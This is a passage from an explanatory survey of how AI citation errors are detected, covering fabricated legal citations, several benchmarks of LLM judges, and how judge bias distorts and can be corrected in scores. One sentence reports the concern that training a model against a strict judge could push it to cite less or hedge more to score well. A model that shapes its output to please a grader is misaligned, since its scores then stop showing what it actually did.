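Courts have dealt with invented sources since 2023, when a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that by November 2026, a public database kept by Damien Charlotin listed more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide involving AI-fabricated material. Most involve people who represented themselves. A separate UK count, Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, includes suspected cases and had reached 100 by October. Both totals depend on someone noticing the fabrication, so we can't tell from them what share of filings contain one.

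A search of court records can expose an invented case, but not a real case that doesn't support the lawyer's point, which was by far the more common error in the test of Colombian law. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tests whether models can catch this more common error. Verma took real citations from about 2,000 examples in court opinions and 750 in legal briefs and altered some of them in one of three ways. He replaced the case with an unrelated one or with another case from the same opinion, or he changed only the page number, which legal citations often include. The model received the passage and the text of the cited page, or the whole document if the citation gave no page, and had to decide whether the source supported the point.

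The table gives the share of altered citations that each model caught in court opinions, and the share of valid ones it wrongly rejected:

| Model (tested in 2026) | Unrelated case | Case from the same opinion | Right case, wrong page | Valid citations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.8% | 93.0% | 44.3% | 7.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
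| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% |

Nearly every model spotted an unrelated case, but none caught more than 61% of the wrong pages. They did better on briefs, where the best result was 82.7%. Verma attributes the misses to models accepting a page because it discussed the same topic. This is the same gap between relevance and support, except that here the model was given the right page of text and didn't need to search for it.

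Some of the misses may be errors in the test's labels. Courts often discuss a point over several pages, so a citation changed from page 105 to page 112 may still be correct. Some citations labeled valid may also have been wrong from the start, since Verma assumed that the original lawyers and judges had cited correctly. Three legal analysts agreed with the expected labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs, but they checked only 23 citations from each set.

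When told to verify that the cited page supports the claim, models caught 10 to 28 percentage points more of the citations to the wrong page of a court opinion, but they also rejected more valid citations. Ordinary software can confirm that a case exists and that the cited page falls within it, but someone still has to read the page to check that it supports the claim.

### Quotations that aren't in the source

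A quotation should be the easiest citation to verify, because a program can search the source for the exact words. One court filing that Verma reproduces cites *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a real case, with the correct volume and page, and quotes it as saying that counsel's "duty to supervise is nondelegable". The quotation fits the principles in that line of cases, but it appears nowhere in the opinion. The citation would pass a check of the case name and probably a check of the topic. A text search of the full opinion would show that the quotation is false, provided that the software ignores harmless differences such as line breaks.

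Such a search can't show that the quotation supports the claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests clinical answers, therefore uses a program to check that each quotation appears word for word in its source, and then an LLM judge to decide whether the quotations fully support the claim.

Removing the quotation marks from a fabricated quotation keeps a search for quoted text from catching it, but doesn't correct the claim. Brinsa's blog post *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in his filing did not exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

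Even an exact quotation can mislead if the surrounding text changes its meaning, such as when a court states an argument in order to reject it. Hirsch and colleagues' study gives some idea of how often quotations lose this context. The searchers copied snippets word for word from web pages, so every snippet would pass a text search. When the study's judge compared each snippet with its full page, the page did not support 3.8% of the snippets in AI-Q and 6.4% in MS-Agent.

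## Can automatic judges recognise insufficient evidence?

In most of the benchmarks so far, an entailment model or an LLM judge decides whether the cited evidence supports a claim. The judge can err by accepting a claim that the evidence doesn't support or by rejecting one that it does.

### How a judge's errors distort a score

Suppose a system writes 1,000 claims and its citations fully support 700 of them. If the judge accepts 95% of the supported claims (665) and 30% of the unsupported ones (90), it accepts 755 in total. The benchmark score is then 75.5%, although the true figure is 70%.

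More generally, let *p* be the true share of supported claims, *s* the share of supported claims that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of unsupported claims that it accepts. The reported score is then:

*a* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

With the same judge (*s* = 0.95, *f* = 0.30), the bias changes as systems improve:

| Claims truly supported | Score the judge reports | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
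| 50% | 62.5% | +12.5 |
| 70% | 75.5% | +5.5 |
| 90% | 88.5% | −1.5 |
| 98% | 93.7% | −4.3 |
| 100% | 95.0% | −5.0 |

This judge scores systems too high when fewer than about 86% of their claims are supported, and too low when more are. At about 86%, its two kinds of error cancel out and the score is right. It also understates improvement, so a rise from 70% to 90% appears as 13 points instead of 20.

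Individual verdicts become less useful as systems improve. When 98% of the 1,000 claims are supported, the judge rejects 63, and 49 of those rejections are mistakes.

### AttributionBench: details that judges miss

*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combines seven datasets in which people judged whether evidence supports a claim. One comes from the 2023 audit of four search engines. The automatic judge receives a claim with all its evidence joined together and answers "attributable" or "not attributable". Half the claims in each dataset are supported, and the score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels.

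GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on about 13,000 examples, scored 77.7 on new claims from the four datasets it had trained on and 81.9 on the other three. GPT-4, which was not fine-tuned but was told to reason step by step, scored 73.3 and 78.9. TRUE, the much smaller entailment model that ALCE uses, scored 72.2 and 80.5, about the same as GPT-4.

The hardest dataset was ExpertQA, which has questions written by specialists. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 wrongly accepted a claim in 32.8% of all ExpertQA cases. Since half of the claims lacked support, it accepted about two-thirds of the unsupported ones. Stricter prompts did little to help GPT-3.5, because they mostly replaced wrong acceptances with wrong rejections.

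Li and colleagues also read 321 of GPT-3.5's errors and found that the model had missed or misread a detail in 66% of them. One passage described a man who seemed to have been a party leader and to have fallen out of favour with the regime, and GPT-3.5 accepted it as evidence that he became a traitor.

They attribute another 26.8% of the errors to annotators seeing more than the model did. The annotators read whole web pages, but the model received only the excerpts they copied out. Some labels may therefore be right for the page but wrong for the excerpt.

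Checking such labels is also error-prone. One claim was that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002. According to the excerpt, by 2026 it will have been 24 years since Ireland last played in the finals. Li and colleagues list this case as a label problem because they think the claim can't be inferred from the excerpt. But 2026 minus 24 is 2002, so the annotator was probably right to accept the claim and GPT-3.5 was wrong to reject it.

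### CAQA: deleting a fact from the evidence

AttributionBench's two labels don't distinguish partial support from no support. Hu and colleagues' CAQA benchmark has four categories: supportive, insufficient (partial support), contradictory and irrelevant.

A program produced the 161,174 examples from a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. In this form, the coup claim would need two facts: (DR Congo, capital, Kinshasa) and (Kinshasa, date of coup attempt, 28 March 2004). The evidence is supportive if the program keeps both facts, insufficient if it deletes one, and contradictory if it changes the date. For irrelevant evidence, the program picks facts that share only the starting point, here the DR Congo. ChatGPT then rewrites the facts as short passages. The label follows from what the program did to the facts, so nobody has to label the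 examples by hand.

The table gives F1 for each category:

| Judge (2023–2024 models) | Supportive | Insufficient | Contradictory | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples in the prompt | 0.771 | 0.456 | 0.745 | 0.473 |
| GPT-4, a few examples | 0.794 | 0.520 | 0.728 | 0.653 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no examples | 0.688 | 0.168 | 0.547 | 0.609 |
| Vicuna 13B, fine-tuned on CAQA | 0.942 | 0.923 | 0.939 | 0.923 |

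None of the judges without fine-tuning scored above 0.52 on insufficient evidence, which they often mistook for full support. Hu and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the keywords that such evidence still shares with the claim. In a separate check of 200 insufficient examples, people found support for 58% of the individual facts in the answers, while GPT-4 found support for 84%.

GPT-4 also did worse when the evidence was spread over several sources. Its F1 was 0.685 when one citation was enough and 0.451 when the facts formed a chain across citations, as in the coup claim. A judge can find a contradiction in the text, but to detect a missing link it must work out which links the claim needs. Hu and colleagues describe the difficulty as nearly universal, though Llama 3.1 70B scored about 0.55 in both cases.

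Fine-tuning seems to solve the problem on CAQA, but not on real examples. Hu and colleagues labelled 215 real examples from ALCE with the same four categories, and the fine-tuned Vicuna scored 0.38 overall on them, compared with 0.93 on CAQA. The model had probably learned what CAQA's artificial examples look like, much as Qiu and colleagues' fact-checking classifiers learned to spot placeholders.

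### LLM-AggreFact: equal accuracy, different errors

The main current leaderboard for this task, LLM-AggreFact, covers 11 datasets with human labels and 29,320 test claims. Its score is balanced accuracy, (*s* + 1 − *f*)/2, averaged over the datasets. Random guessing scores 50%.

The highest published average on 15 November 2026 was 79.45%, for the model nimble-v4-max. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report a statistically tied 79.51% for a system they sell. In October 2025, *HalluGuard* (2025) listed MiniCheck-7B at 77.4%, so the best score has risen by at most about two points in a year.

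On ExpertQA, the six leading models all score between 59% and 61%. GPT-4 did about as badly on that dataset in AttributionBench. The labels may partly explain these low scores. If the annotators relied on parts of a page that the judge never receives, a better judge wouldn't score much higher.

Balanced accuracy also hides the difference between lenient and strict judges. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Jev, a cheap "decision model" that returns a label and a probability instead of text, on 495 LLM-AggreFact claims. GPT-6 Astra scored 73.8% and Jev scored 73.3%, but GPT-6 Astra accepted 14.1% of the unsupported claims, while Jev accepted 23.2%. The published counts imply that GPT-6 Astra also rejected more of the supported claims, about 27% compared with 18% for Jev.

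The table shows what several judges would report for a system whose citations support 70% of its claims, if their error rates stayed the same:

| Judge (October–November 2026) | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | Reported score if the truth is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore's component A, a decision model | 89.5% | 32.2% | 72.3% |
| GauntletScore, all components | 82.5% | 22.5% | 64.5% |
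| GauntletScore's component C, a frontier LLM | 79.7% | 20.5% | 61.9% |
| Jev | 81.8% | 23.2% | 64.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 73.4% | 14.1% | 55.6% |

All but one of these judges would score the system 5 to 14 points too low. Real judges can therefore be biased in the opposite direction from the judge in the worked example. The first three rows come from a different sample than the last two, so judges are directly comparable only within each group.

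### ForceBench: claims that go slightly too far

A claim can also lack support because it is slightly stronger than its source. In *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) test whether judges notice this using ForceBench, which keeps the citation fixed and strengthens the claim. One cited passage contains the phrase "evidence that men may have been more susceptible" to the plague of 1361–1362. The weaker claim is that some evidence suggests men may have been more susceptible, and the stronger one is that they were. A sound judge should rate the stronger claim as less supported or unsupported.

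The test has 198 such pairs. Besides removing doubt, the stronger claims turn an association into a cause, extend a finding to a wider group, present old information as current, or replace a range with an exact number. Two annotators reviewed every candidate pair, and the benchmark includes only pairs whose passage supports the weaker claim but not the stronger one.

Wang and colleagues tested four judges in May 2026: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Flash. When asked only whether the passage supports the claim, the judges failed to score the weaker claim higher in 47.2% of cases. When asked whether the passage justifies the claim at its full strength, they failed in 24.5%. A stricter prompt that didn't list the five kinds of exaggeration worked equally well, so the improvement didn't depend on the list. With a checklist of irrelevant criteria, including fluency and writing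 clarity, the failure rate was 50.9%.

A tie, where both claims get the same score, counts as a failure here. The published averages imply that, with the stricter prompt, nearly all failures were ties and almost none were cases where the judge preferred the stronger claim. A tie could mean that the judge accepted an exaggeration or that it rejected a claim the passage does support. These two errors would push a benchmark's score in opposite directions, and the failure rate doesn't distinguish between them.

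The pairs are deliberately difficult, so 47.2% isn't an estimate of how often judges miss exaggeration in ordinary answers. The effect of the prompt is still a reason for caution, because many benchmarks use the simpler question.

### Planted errors in research reports

Other tests plant errors in long reports. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) has a judge rate an original report and a copy with one edited passage. The edit might attach a citation that doesn't support its claim, or state a conclusion without evidence. The judge succeeds only if it rates the original higher. The best judge, GPT-5.3-Codex, succeeded on 47.5% of 200 report pairs. When the errors were in the record of the agent's work, the best results were 45.7% for reasoning errors (GPT-OSS 120B) and 54.5% for tool-use errors (GPT-5.3-Codex).

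Ties count as failures here too, so these judges weren't doing worse than a coin toss. A judge that rates a long report from 1 to 5 may detect one bad citation and still give both versions a 4. The results therefore mainly show that an overall rating is a poor way to detect a bad citation.

Judging the reports in smaller pieces raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 38.0% to 55.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 32.5% to 56.9%. GauntletScore, which checks a summary one sentence at a time, caught 33 of 57 unsupported news summaries in LLM-AggreFact, while component A, which reads each summary whole, caught 21. These results favour benchmarks that score each sentence separately, as ALCE and TREC do.

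Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight judges on 624 pairs of a claim and a cited web page, all from one report on 25 topics. They altered about 60% of the claims, for example by calling a Taylor series a finite sum when the source defines it as infinite. Six models proposed the gold labels, and a person reviewed them all and settled the disagreements. Only 18.4% of the citations supported their claims, so many of the unaltered claims must also have had citations that didn't support them.

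The judges rejected between 86% and nearly 100% of the altered claims, depending on the type of alteration. They erred more often on good citations, rejecting 18% to 47% of them. The CAQA result was the opposite, probably because many of the altered claims conflict with the source, while CAQA's insufficient evidence just lacks a fact.

On factual support, F1 ranged from 0.649 for GPT-OSS 120B to 0.750 for Claude Opus 4.6, which costs about 49 times as much. The confidence intervals overlap, so the test gives no clear reason to pay for a frontier model. The choice of judge still greatly affects the share of citations rated good. GPT-5.4 mini has an F1 of 0.671, close to that of GPT-OSS 120B, but their error rates imply that GPT-5.4 mini would rate about 26% of the citations as good and GPT-OSS 120B about 12%.

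### Correcting the score with human labels

If a benchmark's authors know their judge's error rates, they can solve the formula for the true share:

*p* = (*a* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

To estimate the judge's error rates, people label a random sample of the system's claims. Suppose they label 200 and find that 140 have support and 60 don't. The judge accepted 133 of the 140 and 18 of the 60, so *s*, its acceptance rate for supported claims, is 0.95, and *f*, its acceptance rate for unsupported claims, is 0.30. If the judge accepts 75.5% of all claims, the estimated share with support is (0.755 − 0.30)/(0.95 − 0.30) = 0.70.

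A small sample leaves the corrected score uncertain. If the judge had happened to accept 12 of the 60 unsupported claims instead of 18, the estimate would be 74%, and if it had accepted 24, the estimate would be 64.5%. A simpler correction is to subtract the amount by which the judge overscored the sample from its score on the full set. The judge accepted 151 of the 200 claims and people accepted 140, so the correction is about 5.5 points.

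The sample used to estimate the judge's error rates has to come from the system under test. Suppose a new version supports 90% of its claims, and the judge accepts 95% of those. The other 10% are near misses, and the judge accepts 60% of them, compared with 30% of the old version's unsupported claims. The judge's score is then 91.5%. Correcting it with the old error rates gives 94.6%, which is further from the true 90%.

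Judges disagree enough to make some correction necessary. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, used five judges to check answers based on scientific papers. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%, depending mostly on how strict the judge was. When three of the judges were compared on 300 citations, they mostly agreed on which were good, but when one flagged a citation as unsupported, another accepted it 60% to 80% of the time.

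Goo and colleagues tested the judges on 208 human-labelled pairs from SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, to see which were right. An attribution model called AttrScore accepted 90% of the supported claims and 46% of the unsupported ones. A DeBERTa entailment model accepted 25% of the supported claims and 3% of the unsupported ones. Goo and colleagues infer that much of the difference between lenient and strict judges comes from strict judges rejecting good citations.

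That is plausible, but the SciFact error rates clearly don't carry over to the systems' answers. A judge that accepts only 25% of supported claims can't accept more than 25% of any set of claims, yet DeBERTa accepted at least 82% of the citations in those answers. With its SciFact error rates, the correction formula gives a true share of supported citations of about 360%.

Goo and colleagues use human labels to decide which citations a person should review, rather than to correct the percentage. The judge scores how likely each citation is to support its claim. Suppose people have labelled 99 citations as unsupported. The method sorts these from lowest to highest score and takes the 90th score as the threshold. It then flags every new citation that scores at or below that threshold. If a new unsupported citation resembles the labelled ones, it is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions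 among them, so the method has at least a 90% chance of flagging it.

The guarantee fails if the labelled examples are too easy. Goo and colleagues first set the threshold using irrelevant passages from the same paper as the correct passage. This threshold was meant to catch 90% of bad citations, but it caught only 37% of the unsupported claims in SciFact, where the cited text is on topic. Setting it with harder examples restored the guarantee, but people then had more flagged citations to review.

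### When to rely on an automatic judge

The best argument for automatic judges is cost. At the 2023 rates that *AttributionBench* cites, human labels for a thousand claims cost about $1,000. The same work costs $8.93 with GPT-6 Astra and about five cents with Jev, according to Do Rosario and Atef. Researchers can also run the same judge on every system and every new version, while a new group of annotators may interpret the guidelines differently. Human labels also contain errors.

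Those advantages make automatic judges good enough to compare systems that differ clearly. GPT-4o ranked TREC's systems much as the assessors did, despite disagreeing with them on many labels, and CiteEval's judge followed human ratings better than an entailment model did. The comparison becomes unreliable if one system's errors are harder to spot than another's, or if one system was trained to score well with the judge. Leung and colleagues point out that training a model with a judge that rejects many good citations could lead the model to cite less or hedge more.

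Judges are also more reliable when the answer is stated in the text. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) compared Jev with GPT-6 on general evaluation tasks. Jev came within three points of GPT-6 wherever it could read the verdict directly from the text, but fell behind where it had to derive the verdict, as in mathematics and logic. Checking a date against one passage is the easier kind of task. Citation benchmarks most need a good judge when several passages, say three, must together establish a claim, and that task is closer to the harder kind.

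Adding more judges may not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 84 cases in which Jev confidently disagreed with the gold label on grading tasks other than citation. A panel of three LLMs gave the same answer as Jev in at least 82 of them. Some of those labels may be wrong, but a vote among the judges wouldn't reveal which. GauntletScore combines three models, but its lead over the best of them on a sample of claims was not statistically significant. The problem may be worse when a judge assesses its own model's answers. GPT-4 was about 85% accurate when judging answers from Bing's chatbot, which also ran on GPT-4, and *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* warns that this overlap may have biased the result.

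Human labels are therefore hard to avoid when a benchmark reports what share of claims have sufficient evidence, or when someone will act on a single verdict. For ordinary claims, 200 labels per system would cost about $200 at the 2023 rate, so cost hardly justifies publishing an uncorrected percentage. Medical and legal claims need experts, who cost more.
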